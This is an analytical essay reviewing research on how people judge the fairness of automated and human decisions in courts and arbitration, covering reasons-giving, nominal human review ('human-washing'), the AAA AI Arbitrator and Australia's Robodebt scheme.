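*Procedural Justice in Felony Cases* (Casper, Tyler and Fisher, 1988) found that fair procedure mattered to defendants' satisfaction whatever the result, and that the fairness of the sentence mattered too. The study reanalysed interviews with 411 felony defendants in three American cities, conducted soon after their arrest and again when their cases were over, to test sceptics' view that procedure would matter less to people facing prison. *Having Their Day in Court* (Casper, 1978), which drew on interviews with felony defendants in Detroit, Phoenix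 and Baltimore, found that a defendant's view of his treatment depended heavily on how he thought his sentence compared with others for the same crime. A machine that sentenced consistently might do well by that standard, provided defendants could see what others had received.

Lind, MacCoun and colleagues (1989), in *The Perception of Justice*, interviewed 286 litigants on both sides of fairly small injury claims in three American counties. The litigants rated trials and court-arranged arbitration hearings above settlement conferences led by a judge. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Lind, MacCoun and colleagues, 1990), from the same project, reports that litigants also thought trials and arbitration were fairer than private settlements, apparently because their case was treated with more respect at a hearing. Their ratings had little to do with the result, the cost or the delay. This is a problem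 for supporters of automation, who mostly promise cheaper and faster decisions.

*The Two Psychologies of Conflict Resolution* (Tyler, Huo and Lind, 1999) compares how strongly people's satisfaction with a process is related to fair treatment and to the outcome. One of its four studies used a national survey of injured Americans, 223 of whom had claimed compensation and received some money. Each factor's weight is the number of standard deviations by which satisfaction with the process rises when that factor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same. Fair treatment had a weight of 0.54, and the amount of money had a weight of −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

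The team then replaced the amount with claimants' own opinions of whether it was adequate, and the weights became 0.90 for treatment and 0.08 for money. The two pairs of weights can't both be right if the same people answered the same questions, because the first pair implies a correlation between fair treatment and satisfaction of at most 0.60 and the second implies at least 0.82. Treatment matters more than money in both, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Everyone in this analysis had been paid something, so nobody had lost outright.

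### Does fair treatment make people accept a decision?

Most of this evidence is correlational. A man who is angry about his fine may call the judge rude, and a litigant who is pleasant to the judge may get more courtesy in return. People usually answer the questions about fairness and satisfaction in the same interview, so a high weight may partly mean that both questions measure the same feeling. Research on people who had been through trials has found that winning makes the procedure seem fairer.

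The evidence that fair treatment makes people obey, and not just feel satisfied with the judge, is weaker still. Tyler's 1990 book on why people obey the law relied on what Chicago residents said about their own lawbreaking. In a 2017 review, mostly of research on policing, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep found that people who felt fairly treated tended to report obeying the law more, but found very little evidence that the treatment was the cause.

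Defenders can reply that experiments going back to John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's work in the 1970s assign procedures at random, which rules out most of these alternatives. In such experiments, a chance to speak makes a procedure seem fairer even to people who don't expect to influence the result. Chen and colleagues also randomised whether John Smith had a hearing, and readers gave higher ratings when he did. So procedure affects how fair a decision seems. It is much less certain that feeling fairly treated makes people more likely to pay what they owe months later.

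The findings may also not apply everywhere. For *What is Procedural Justice?*, Tyler (1988) interviewed 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or courts, and found that their idea of a fair procedure depended on the situation they had been in, not on who they were. A machine might therefore satisfy people in one kind of case and not in another. In China, researchers have generally found that people judge the courts mainly by results.

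### When participants' own money is at stake

Experiments can give people something to lose without involving a court. In *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025), four players each received 200 points, worth real money, and could keep them or put them into a shared project. Every player then received half the total contributed. The rules required players to contribute everything, and anyone who held points back had to choose whether the computer or a fifth player would punish them.

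In one version, both punishers had to follow the same table. A player who had kept 100 points, and gained 50 by doing so, would lose 95. A second version added a harsher table, under which that player would lose 150. The computer picked between the tables at random, and the human was free to choose. In a third version, players didn't know how large the penalty would be.

Players who had broken the rule badly preferred the computer when the penalty was uncertain, perhaps because they expected a human to be angry. They rated punishments from humans and computers as about equally fair, except when the human could have used the harsher table but chose the milder one. Players then rated the penalty as fairer than the same penalty from the computer. They seem to have valued the mercy as well as the points. However, players had picked their own punishers, so those who rated humans may have differed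 from those who rated computers. Also, nobody disputed the facts, whereas many litigants think they did nothing wrong.

Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, studied how people want someone else to divide their earnings. Participants, nearly all of them students, earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting exercise and a puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. Each member of a pair chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's tokens. If they disagreed, chance decided whose choice counted.

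The human was another participant, who received a flat fee and was told to be fair. The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people in an earlier survey. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other had earned none, 76 per cent of them left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with 76 per cent probability.

The 192 participants each chose between a human and an algorithm six times, and they picked the algorithm about 64 per cent of the time. Chugunova and Luhan tested whether they did so to avoid a prejudiced human. At the start, every participant had chosen a favourite from two paintings, a trivial choice known to make people favour others who chose the same one. In one version of the experiment, the human learned which painting each participant had picked, but this made no difference to how often participants chose the algorithm.

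Participants then rated the decisions on seven-point scales. For the same division of tokens, they rated a human's decision about a quarter of a point higher than an automated one for both fairness and satisfaction. Getting the decider they had wanted didn't affect their ratings.

Losing tokens mattered more, lowering the fairness rating by 0.90 points, as did a division that followed no consistent principle, which lowered it by 1.38. The algorithm divided tokens inconsistently in 13 per cent of its decisions, compared with 3 per cent for the humans, because it treated each kind of token separately. That would lower its average rating by about another 0.14 points (10 per cent of 1.38), which a better algorithm could avoid.

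The quarter-point fairness gap depends on how the ratings are compared. The team found it by comparing each participant's ratings of different decisions. When they compared ratings across participants instead, the gap fell to 0.14 points and was no longer statistically significant. It was 0.12 points when they added 134 people who had been given no choice of decider.

Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied the question in a real but low-stakes setting. They randomly assigned 39 university courses to different versions of a procedure for allocating presentation and project topics. In some courses, the lecturer told students that an AI would allocate the topics. In others, the lecturer claimed to be doing it and paused for a few minutes to make this believable. The same simple matching program allocated the topics in every course.

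The 329 students in the analysis rated the AI and the lecturer almost equally. Weighting the published averages by the number of students gives overall fairness ratings of 3.71 out of 5 for the AI and 3.78 for the lecturer. The data were about five times as likely if the decider made no difference as under the alternative hypothesis the team tested. Students who liked their topics, however, gave much higher ratings for fairness and trust.

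This doesn't prove that a good result made the procedure seem fair. Students rated how favourable their topic was in the same survey, so someone annoyed by the procedure may have marked down the topic too. The team could have checked this using each topic's rank in the student's original preferences. Students may also still have viewed the two deciders slightly differently, since trust averaged 3.84 for the AI and 4.07 for the lecturer. A student who gets her third choice of topic has much less reason to care who decided than a tenant who loses her home.

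### Why people choose one decider and prefer another's decisions

Tyler and colleagues argue that people choose a procedure by asking what they will get from it, but judge it afterwards by how it treated them. They compared the weights of the two factors before and after a dispute:

| | Result, before | Treatment, before | Result, after | Treatment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 774 students, personal conflicts | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
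| 346 students, dealings with a professor | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Injury claimants | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| 409 employees, suing an employer | 0.51 and 0.64 | 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The employees have two figures for "before" because they imagined being fired in two different ways.

The pattern is consistent, but the comparison is rough. Except for the injury claimants, people imagined a dispute in the "before" columns and remembered a real one in the "after" columns. The injury claimants had to recall their earlier expectations, which explained only 2 per cent of the differences in how far they pursued their claims. None of the four studies followed the same people from their choice to the result.

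The theory fits the players who avoided a human punisher when they had most to fear. It explains the redistribution experiment less well, because neither the human nor the algorithm met the participants or listened to them, so participants had hardly any treatment to judge. Another possibility is that people choosing a decider compare two general descriptions, and the views of several hundred people may sound safer than one stranger's whim. Once they see an actual division, they may assume that a human had a reason for it. Chugunova and Luhan similarly suggest that the algorithm's lack of intentions might explain its lower ratings.

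Both results can also be true without anyone changing their mind. If 64 out of 100 people slightly prefer the algorithm and the other 36 strongly dislike its decisions, a majority prefers the algorithm even though it gets the lower average rating.

In the topic allocations, students' ratings depended mostly on the result, even afterwards. This need not contradict Tyler and colleagues, because every student went through nearly the same brief procedure. Treatment that barely varies can't explain much of the variation in ratings.

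The number of people who choose an AI arbitrator is poor evidence of how they will feel about its decision. They may choose it because it is cheap and quick, and then mind that nobody listened. Conversely, Tyler and colleagues point out that few people choose mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties reach their own agreement, but those who try it tend to like it. They suggest that this may justify making people try it. The same argument for machine judges would need evidence that people approve of them after using them.

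### Asking people whom a machine has judged

These studies cover litigants whose cases no machine decided, and people who faced a machine but had no legal claim. A survey of parties whose legal claims a machine decided, or whose awards it drafted, would address this gap. Documents-only arbitration would be a sensible place to start, because the American Arbitration Association already offers AI-drafted awards for some construction disputes, and parties with similar disputes can still have a human draft the award. Ideally, parties who agreed to take part would be randomly assigned to an AI or human drafter.

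The survey should include both sides of each case and people who gave up halfway. Leaving out the worst-off is an easy mistake. For example, the Center for Court Innovation's *Improving Courtroom Communication* (2014) surveyed defendants before and after seven judges had a day's training in fair procedure, but it included only those who were out of custody and had received a light sentence such as probation or a fine.

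A survey about automated adjudicators should also question people more than once. Shestowsky asked litigants at the start of their cases how attractive they found each available procedure. After their cases ended, the Resolution Systems Institute recounts, she asked them how fair the procedure had been. Those who had attended a mediation or negotiation rated it fairer than those who had attended a trial or arbitration rated theirs, but there was no such difference among people who hadn't attended. The survey should therefore record whether each party took part in person, online or only on paper.

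The best time to ask the parties how they were treated is after they have made their case but before they know the result. If a claimant says at that point that the system misunderstood her, she can't be saying so because she lost. The researchers should ask again after the award and compare the two answers.

Comparing only claimants who lost, to remove the effect of the result, can mislead if the machine rejects more claims than the human does. Suppose that out of every 100 claimants, 50 would win before either decider, 30 would lose before either, and 20 would lose only before the machine. The 30 with weak claims rate their treatment 3 out of 7 whoever decides. The 20 with better claims are angrier and rate it 2. The average rating is then 2.6 among those who lose before the machine and 3 among those who lose before the human, even though nobody in the example minds being judged by a machine.

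To avoid this, the human and the machine could each decide every case separately, with a lottery determining which award the parties receive. The researchers would then compare only the people who would have lost either way. If ratings varied as much as they did among Chen and colleagues' readers, detecting a half-point gap would take about 200 of these people in each group. If 30 per cent of claimants would lose either way, each group would need nearly 700 claimants. Detecting a quarter-point gap would take four times as many.

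The researchers should also check what people do. Payment records would show whether losers who felt badly treated were slower to pay, and court files would show how many challenged the award. People might give a machine lower ratings and still pay its awards on time, or give it polite ratings and then refuse to pay.

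## Whether reasons or a human reviewer close the gap

In the John Smith experiments by Chen and colleagues, holding a hearing raised the machine's rating, but the rating stayed below that of a human judge who also held one. A court could also have the machine explain its decisions or have a human check them.

### Letters with reasons

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed three official letters to 4,250 Germans, who matched the population in age, gender and education. One letter answered a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, another answered an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, and the third answered a student applying for a master's degree. Half the participants saw letters with an official's signature. The rest saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated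 from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the office had treated the applicant, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

The letters also gave different reasons. The mother always learned that there was no place for her daughter, but some letters gave no reason. Some added only that the office had followed "the applicable regulations", from which she could learn nothing. Others stated the general rule that places depend on the capacity of the centres a parent selects. The most detailed letters also applied this rule to her case, giving either a causal reason (the centres she had chosen were full) or a counterfactual one (she might have received an offer if she had chosen centres further from home).

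The regression results imply these average ratings across the three letters, in points above or below a human decision with no reasons:

| Reason in the letter | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| General rule | +0.34 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| Rule and counterfactual | +0.74 | +0.53 | 0.21 |
| Rule and cause | +0.82 | +0.64 | 0.19 |

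Giving reasons about the applicant's own case raised the machine's rating by 1.1 or 1.2 points and the official's by 0.7 or 0.8, which cut the gap between them by about two-thirds. A machine that gave such reasons scored well above an official who gave none, but when both gave the same reasons, the official still scored higher.

It is less certain that the gap ever closes completely. With a causal reason, the gap fell to 0.06 points for the student but was still a statistically significant 0.26 for the mother. It was 0.18 for the asylum seeker, which is not significant, but the true figure could be as high as 0.4.

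The more detailed letters were also longer, and people may simply have liked getting a fuller answer. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because the student's letter had by far the longest general rule, and stating it barely raised the rating. All three cases had fairly clear criteria, and Henning and Langenbach leave open how reasons would work in cases that require more discretion, as sentencing does.

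### Reasons that satisfy and reasons that are true

The phrase about applicable regulations raised ratings by 0.3 or 0.4 points, although any office that obeys the law could put it in every letter. When an official had decided the student's application, participants rated this phrase about as highly as a full explanation of her case and higher than the general rule, so an office could have received similar ratings without explaining its decision.

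Even a true and specific reason can hide what matters. Suppose the mother would have received a place if she had chosen a centre further away, or if she had been married. Both counterfactuals are true, but the second shows that the office discriminates against single parents. If the letter mentions only the first, she will probably blame her own choice of centres. Henning and Langenbach point out that a decision often has several counterfactual explanations, and that a truthful one may involve criteria the law forbids.

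A language model can write a specific reason for any decision, but nothing guarantees that the reason produced the decision. Human judges have the same problem. None of the federal judges who decided the war crimes appeal mentioned sympathy for the defendant, though it strongly influenced their votes.

A machine's reasons are easier to test than a judge's. An auditor can add a more distant daycare centre to the mother's application and run it again. If she still gets no place, the stated reason was false. If she gets one, the choice of centre mattered, but the auditor has to change her marital status in another copy to find out whether that mattered too. An applicant who has only the letter can't run these tests, so her satisfaction with the reason isn't evidence that it is complete.

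### Adding a human

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans to rate four ways of making official decisions. In two of them, a human or an algorithm decided alone. In the other two, a human with the final say received the algorithm's assessment. One version said that the human would always analyse the case as well. The other said that the decision would usually rest on the algorithm alone and that the human would only sometimes do an analysis. Each participant rated one of these procedures in three settings, from 1 to 7, without learning how any case turned out:

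| | Predicting where violent crime will occur | School admissions | Placing refugees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm, human always analyses | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm, human sometimes analyses | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

On average, people preferred the combination with full human analysis to a human alone, in considerable part because they thought it would be more accurate. That belief may be wrong, since seeing a risk score did not measurably improve judges' accuracy in the Dane County trial. But beliefs about accuracy did not explain why people disliked the algorithm on its own. They thought it was about as accurate as the human and still rated it as less fair.

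Full human analysis also saves no work, because the human does everything he would have done without the algorithm. A version in which he usually skips the analysis does save work, and on average people rated it about the same as a human alone. In school admissions, though, they rated it clearly lower. In policing, they rated a human alone no higher than the algorithm, perhaps because many Americans distrust the police.

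Chen and colleagues, including Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, studied this question for courtroom decisions in two experiments with 7,651 participants, published in July 2026. Participants rated bail, sentencing and arbitration decisions made by a human judge, an algorithm, or a hybrid procedure in which a judge consults an algorithm's recommendation before making the final decision. The team also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, both in the hybrid procedure and when the judge worked alone. This helps to distinguish a dislike of hasty judges in general from a specific objection to judges who check an algorithm hastily.

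The hybrid procedure eliminated the gap between the human judge and the algorithm, and a minimal review was enough to do it.

The experiments were large enough that this result is hard to dismiss. The Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) describes an earlier draft that reported the same effect from more than 4,800 observations. If these were spread evenly over the five versions and the ratings varied as much as in the second John Smith experiment, a quarter-point difference between a thorough and a brief review would probably have been detectable.

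The smaller experiment by Demir and colleagues suggests the same. Participants viewed a decision attributed to a human and an AI together much like the same decision attributed to a human alone. But each version had fewer than 100 participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Studies in which the human helped less

Merz, Shollo and Hopf (2026) found the opposite in *Procedural Justice and The Limits Of Explanations In Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their 224 participants judged ethically sensitive decisions from the point of view of the person affected, and rated the procedure as less fair when a human and an AI decided together than when either decided alone. Explanations raised all three ratings somewhat but did not make up for the joint procedure's lower score. The joint procedure seems to have scored lower mainly because people saw it as less benevolent. Merz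 and colleagues call the effect "Hybrid Dysphoria", a discomfort with not knowing whether the human or the machine really decided.

This result is much weaker evidence than the one from 7,651 people because so few participants were spread over six versions, but it suggests that how a court describes the arrangement may matter. "A judge and an AI decided" leaves it unclear who is responsible, unlike "A judge reviewed the recommendation." *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) also cites an earlier study in which the chance to contest an algorithm's decisions made it seem fairer, but which found no evidence that human oversight did.

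Pairing a judge with a machine may make the machine more acceptable but also make the judge seem less legitimate, an effect that fairness ratings don't capture. In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) had 1,800 people read about bail and sentencing decisions. Participants generally rated judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than judges who used AI.

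The evidence on race is inconsistent. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the human reviewer removed the whole gap among white participants and among conservatives, but only part of it among black liberals. According to an abstract for a March 2026 talk on the work, black participants also rated the hybrid courts as less fair than white participants did. One plausible explanation is that review by a judge reassures only people who trust judges. Fine and colleagues cite a survey in which 84 per cent of black adults believed that the courts and police treat black people less fairly than white people.

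But Fine and colleagues' own experiment found that black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than white and Hispanic participants did. Black participants in the Hermstrüwer and Langenbach study also gave higher fairness ratings, mostly because they thought the procedures were more accurate. The participants in the two studies came from different places and answered different questions, so it would be rash to conclude much about what black Americans think of machine judges. Still, it seems clear that an average rating can hide a group whom a human reviewer doesn't reassure, and in American courts that group may include many defendants.

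### Human-washing

Chen and colleagues warn that if a brief review wins as much approval as a thorough one, as their result suggests, a court can make a bad algorithm acceptable by hiring someone to sign its decisions. They call this human-washing, and write that nominal oversight "may legitimize substantively flawed algorithmic processes".

People's approval can't validate a procedure if they would approve of it just as much without the part meant to protect them. Suppose a court cuts its reviewers' time from an hour per case to two minutes, and the reviewers stop noticing when the machine has misread a contract. More people lose cases they should have won, but the court's fairness ratings stay the same. An administrator who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the cut had done no harm.

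Research on people who work with machines gives little support for an assumption participants may have made, that a judge who looks only briefly would still notice anything badly wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews evidence of automation bias, the tendency of people, including experts, to defer to an automated system and examine the case less closely themselves. It adds that people who do use their discretion can introduce new inconsistency and bias instead of correcting the machine's. *Better together* explains that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight mainly to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A reviewer who only reassures the public does not reduce those risks.

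But people do care somewhat how much the human does. In the Hermstrüwer and Langenbach study, they rated the procedure 0.36 points lower when the human only sometimes analysed the case than when he always did. The 2026 experiments found no such difference, perhaps because they described the human's role differently. Their judge still looked at the case, if only briefly, whereas participants in the older study read that the human would usually rely on the algorithm alone. People may object to a nominal reviewer when they are told plainly that he is nominal, but a court that wanted to human-wash its decisions would have strong reason not to tell them.

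### Telling a real review from a signature

A court can measure whether its reviewers do anything useful. Suppose a machine drafts 1,000 awards in refund disputes, each of which either grants or refuses the refund, and 100 of the drafts are wrong. Three reviewers each check all 1,000:

| | Drafts changed | Changes that were right | Wrong awards issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
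| Changes drafts at random | 100 | 10 | 180 |
| Reads the files | 100 | 70 | 60 |

A customer who knows only that a human had the final say has no way to tell these reviewers apart.

The time a reviewer spends on each case is the easiest thing to record. A very short time can expose a sham review, since nobody can read a 300-page file in four minutes. But a long time proves little, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, or read it carefully and still defer to the draft.

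The override rate is the share of drafts that the reviewer changes. A rate near zero can mean either that the machine is excellent or that the reviewer isn't checking. A high rate doesn't show whether the reviewer is helping, either. The second and third reviewers both changed 10 per cent of the drafts, but one nearly doubled the errors while the other cut them by 40 per cent. When there are only two possible results, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

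The accuracy of overrides is therefore the most important measure, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that there is little evidence on it even for risk scores, which judges override often. To measure it, a court could have a panel of experienced arbitrators decide a random sample of the disputes again without seeing the machine's or the reviewer's decisions. The sample has to include drafts that the reviewer approved, because those contain the errors he missed. The careful reviewer in the table approved 900 drafts, 30 of which were wrong, so a sample of 300 approved drafts would contain about 10 errors.

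This works for refund disputes, but in bail cases the court couldn't check the overrides that sent someone to jail. In sentencing, a panel could identify only plain mistakes, such as someone else's conviction being counted against the defendant. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives data errors and unusual facts as reasons to let a judge override a rule. If reviewers had to record which of these led to each override, others could check at least the claims about bad data, even in sentencing.

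A court could also plant errors to test its reviewers. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts students' work with a deliberately wrong score and told them that either a human or an AI had assigned it. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22 per cent further from the right mark if they believed an AI had assigned the score than if they believed a human had. Only the label differed, so the label itself made them worse at correcting the mistake.

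A court supervisor could test reviewers by adding 100 drafts with known errors to their queue and withdrawing them before any party received them. If a reviewer caught only 12, his signature would offer little protection against errors of that kind. The planted errors would have to resemble those the machine actually makes, since a reviewer who spots a wrong date may still miss a misapplied rule.

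To measure how much the draft sways reviewers, the court could withhold it in a random share of cases. Suppose reviewers reach the machine's result 80 per cent of the time without the draft and 99 per cent of the time with it. The draft then changes their decision in almost one case in five. They may have found its arguments good, or they may have stopped thinking, and the panel's decisions in the same cases would help to show which.

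A single test wouldn't be enough. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* treats a judge's readiness to follow a machine as dependent on conditions rather than fixed. A reviewer who knows that the supervisor is planting errors will probably check more carefully than usual, so the court would have to keep measuring at unannounced times and under the normal workload.

These figures would be useful wherever a human signs a machine's draft, including the American Arbitration Association's AI-drafted awards. They would also allow a better experiment on public opinion. Participants could read that a judge spent four minutes on each file and missed 88 of 100 planted errors, instead of reading that his review was "brief". If they still rated the procedure as highly as one with a careful judge, human-washing would work even on people who knew about it. If their ratings fell, a court that had to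 publish its figures would find it much harder to win approval by having a judge sign the machine's drafts.

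## What systems in use and the law require and reveal

The American Arbitration Association is well placed to measure what a human reviewer adds, because every case its AI Arbitrator handles ends with a person checking the AI's draft. The Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, set out who does what.

### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

To begin an AI-led arbitration with the American Arbitration Association, the claimant pays $2,500 and files a short account of the dispute. The respondent then has 10 business days to agree to the process. If the respondent refuses, the association refunds the fee, and a case whose contract already calls for the association's arbitration goes to a human arbitrator in the usual way. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the timetable could start once the deadline for a response had passed, but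 the 2026 version starts it only after the respondent has agreed.

The claimant submits evidence and legal argument, the respondent answers, and the claimant replies, with 10 business days for each step. Neither the system nor the human arbitrator may consider anything else. The system summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, lists the key issues and builds a timeline. Both parties can correct these summaries. In *The surprising case for AI judges*, a February 2026 interview with The Verge, Bridget McCormack, then the association's chief executive, says she had at first undervalued this opportunity for correction. It gives the parties a kind of voice and a chance to fix misunderstandings before the decision. Few judges offer that chance, so a litigant usually learns that a judge has misunderstood her only when she reads the judgment.

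The AI Arbitrator also picks its own reviewer, a human arbitrator, from the association's list. A party can object to the choice on grounds such as bias, and the association then removes that arbitrator.

According to Feiner's January 2026 magazine feature, *All rise for JudgeGPT*, the arbitrator works through a series of screens. She first confirms or edits the list of key issues. The system then analyses each issue, she comments on the analysis, and the system drafts an award with reasons. She can approve, edit or rewrite the draft. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

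Under the rules, both parties consent to the system making a "preliminary decision". The American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, says that the tool does not decide cases on its own. Both statements can be true, but an arbitrator who starts from a preliminary decision has something to agree with before she has formed a view. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) warns that arbitrators could become reviewers of a machine's output instead of independent adjudicators. Letting the arbitrator edit the issues before any draft exists reduces that risk somewhat, though the system also proposes the issues.

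The parties never see the system's analysis of the issues or its draft award. They also agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in any related lawsuit. After the award, they can ask only for the correction of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. A losing party has almost no way to find out whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it after a glance.

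### What the association has published

Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) reports that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, and quotes an association official as saying that the system is "designed to replicate a human judgment". The benchmark is therefore past arbitrators' decisions, including any mistakes they had in common. Gorer adds that awards are often confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the training cases were typical. Restricting the system to disputes on documents does avoid one serious difficulty, deciding which witness to believe.

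The American Arbitration Association's product page for its AI arbitrator advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent and decisions 20 to 25 per cent sooner, and calls such figures "early results". But *AI Arbitrator* (2025), a leaflet the association produced before the launch, gave nearly the same figures and attributed them to "early testing". In February 2026, three months after the launch, the system had one case on its docket. The advertised savings are therefore probably estimates from tests rather than measurements from finished disputes.

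They also fit poorly with the association's other projections. Feiner reports that similar cases usually take a human arbitrator 60 to 75 days and that the association expects the new process to take 30 to 45. Comparing the midpoints gives a 44 per cent reduction in time, about twice the advertised figure. If the parties use all the time the rules allow, a case takes at least 45 business days, or about nine weeks, not counting the stage at which they check the summaries. The 30-to-45-day projection depends on parties filing early or on counting from a later date.

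There is even less evidence of accuracy. The association's launch announcement says that starting with a narrow class of cases allowed it to test and validate the system, but gives no error rate, number of test cases or definition of a correct award. The product page, from mid-2026, also omits these details and doesn't say how many cases the system has handled, how often arbitrators changed the draft or how many losing parties went to court.

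The association told Feiner that human arbitrators disagree with the system about as often as they disagree with one another. This claim is hard to use without knowing how often arbitrators disagree with one another. It would be reassuring if arbitrators given the same file nearly always reached the same result, but if they agreed only 60 per cent of the time, it would mean that they reject about two in five of the system's drafts, or that the system is as unpredictable as they are.

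The American Arbitration Association said in *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026), from about March, that it expected to extend the system to other disputes later in the year. It could first publish how often its arbitrators changed the winner or the sum awarded, without revealing anything confidential about any party. Some businesses may not wait for those figures, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel raises the possibility that parties will start writing contracts that require a human to decide their disputes.

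### Robot judges in Estonia and China

Writers often cite Estonia and China as places where machines already decide cases. In *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?*, Mystal (2026) writes that Estonia uses AI judges for small claims and that, according to the Chinese government, AI decides millions of cases in China each year.

The story that Estonia planned a "robot judge" for small contract disputes spread after a 2019 magazine article. Estonia's justice ministry denied it in February 2022, saying that the public sector had no such project and no ambition to start one. The ministry was looking at automating procedural steps, which is a much smaller change. German courts, for example, have issued payment orders by computer for decades. These orders settle a great many claims, but only uncontested ones. The computer doesn't examine whether the debt exists, and if the debtor objects,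 the case can go to a judge.

China's courts accept filings online, hold hearings by video and search for similar judgments by computer, and some use language models to draft rulings. The "AI judge" that the Beijing Internet Court presented in 2019 was an animated figure that answered questions about procedure. In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court instructed all Chinese courts that AI must not decide cases in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes, and that judges remain responsible for their rulings.

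That instruction establishes the official position but not what happens in practice. A judge with hundreds of loan disputes and a drafted ruling for each may sign every draft unchanged. Knowing who is really deciding would require figures on how often judges change the drafts, as with the American arbitrators.

Mystal also repeats reports that AI-judged cases in Beijing take 40 days on average, with hearings of 37 minutes, and that litigants accept 98 per cent of the rulings without appeal. These figures appear to cover all cases at the Beijing Internet Court, where human judges preside by video, so they are evidence about online hearings rather than machine judges.

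### Robodebt

Australia ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, that used an unlawful method to make legal claims against people. From 2015, the welfare department compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain why, the program spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

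Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The program averages her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each. It therefore counts A$13,000 as unreported income from her time on benefits, and bills her for the supposed overpayment.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so average earnings could not prove a debt. Like the judge who misremembers the time limit for refunds, Robodebt was invalid but reliable, because it applied the same arithmetic to everyone. An audit that reran its cases, or changed the recipient's name or sex, would not have detected the error.

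In November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. According to a later judgment, it had claimed about A$1.76 billion in such debts from some 433,000 people. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

People could appeal throughout those years, and some won. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not establish a debt. But the tribunal's first level did not publish its decisions, and they did not bind the department in other cases. The department accepted the loss and kept using the method on everyone else, rather than appeal to the upper level, where a ruling would have been public.

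Most recipients never got that far. They had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips from years before, and many paid because they assumed the government's computer was right. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for the court to decide. The government made the concession in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato.

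Each successful appeal corrected one debt but did not change the formula. A department that can drop the cases it is likely to lose also controls which legal questions reach a court. An auditor could have exposed the method within weeks by comparing a few hundred randomly chosen debts with people's payslips. A lawyer could have exposed it sooner by reading the statute, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was unlikely to be lawful.

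### What appeal and reversal rates can show

McCormack cites appeal courts' high reversal rates as evidence that human judges get a lot wrong. Others cite low appeal rates as evidence that litigants accept a system's decisions. Both inferences are weak because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those who lost.

Suppose two courts each decide 10,000 cases. Appeal judges reverse 80 per cent of the wrong decisions that reach them and 10 per cent of the right ones. Losing parties in the second court are poorer, so fewer of them appeal.

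| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong decisions appealed | 100 | 20 |
| Right decisions appealed | 100 | 20 |
| Reversals | 90 | 18 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 45% | 45% |
| Share of decisions never appealed | 98% | 99.6% |

Court B makes twice as many mistakes as Court A, but its reversal rate is the same and its appeal rate is much lower. The 45 per cent reversal rate is far above the true error rate, which is 10 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B. Court A also matches the 98 per cent reported from Beijing, even though one in ten of its decisions is wrong.

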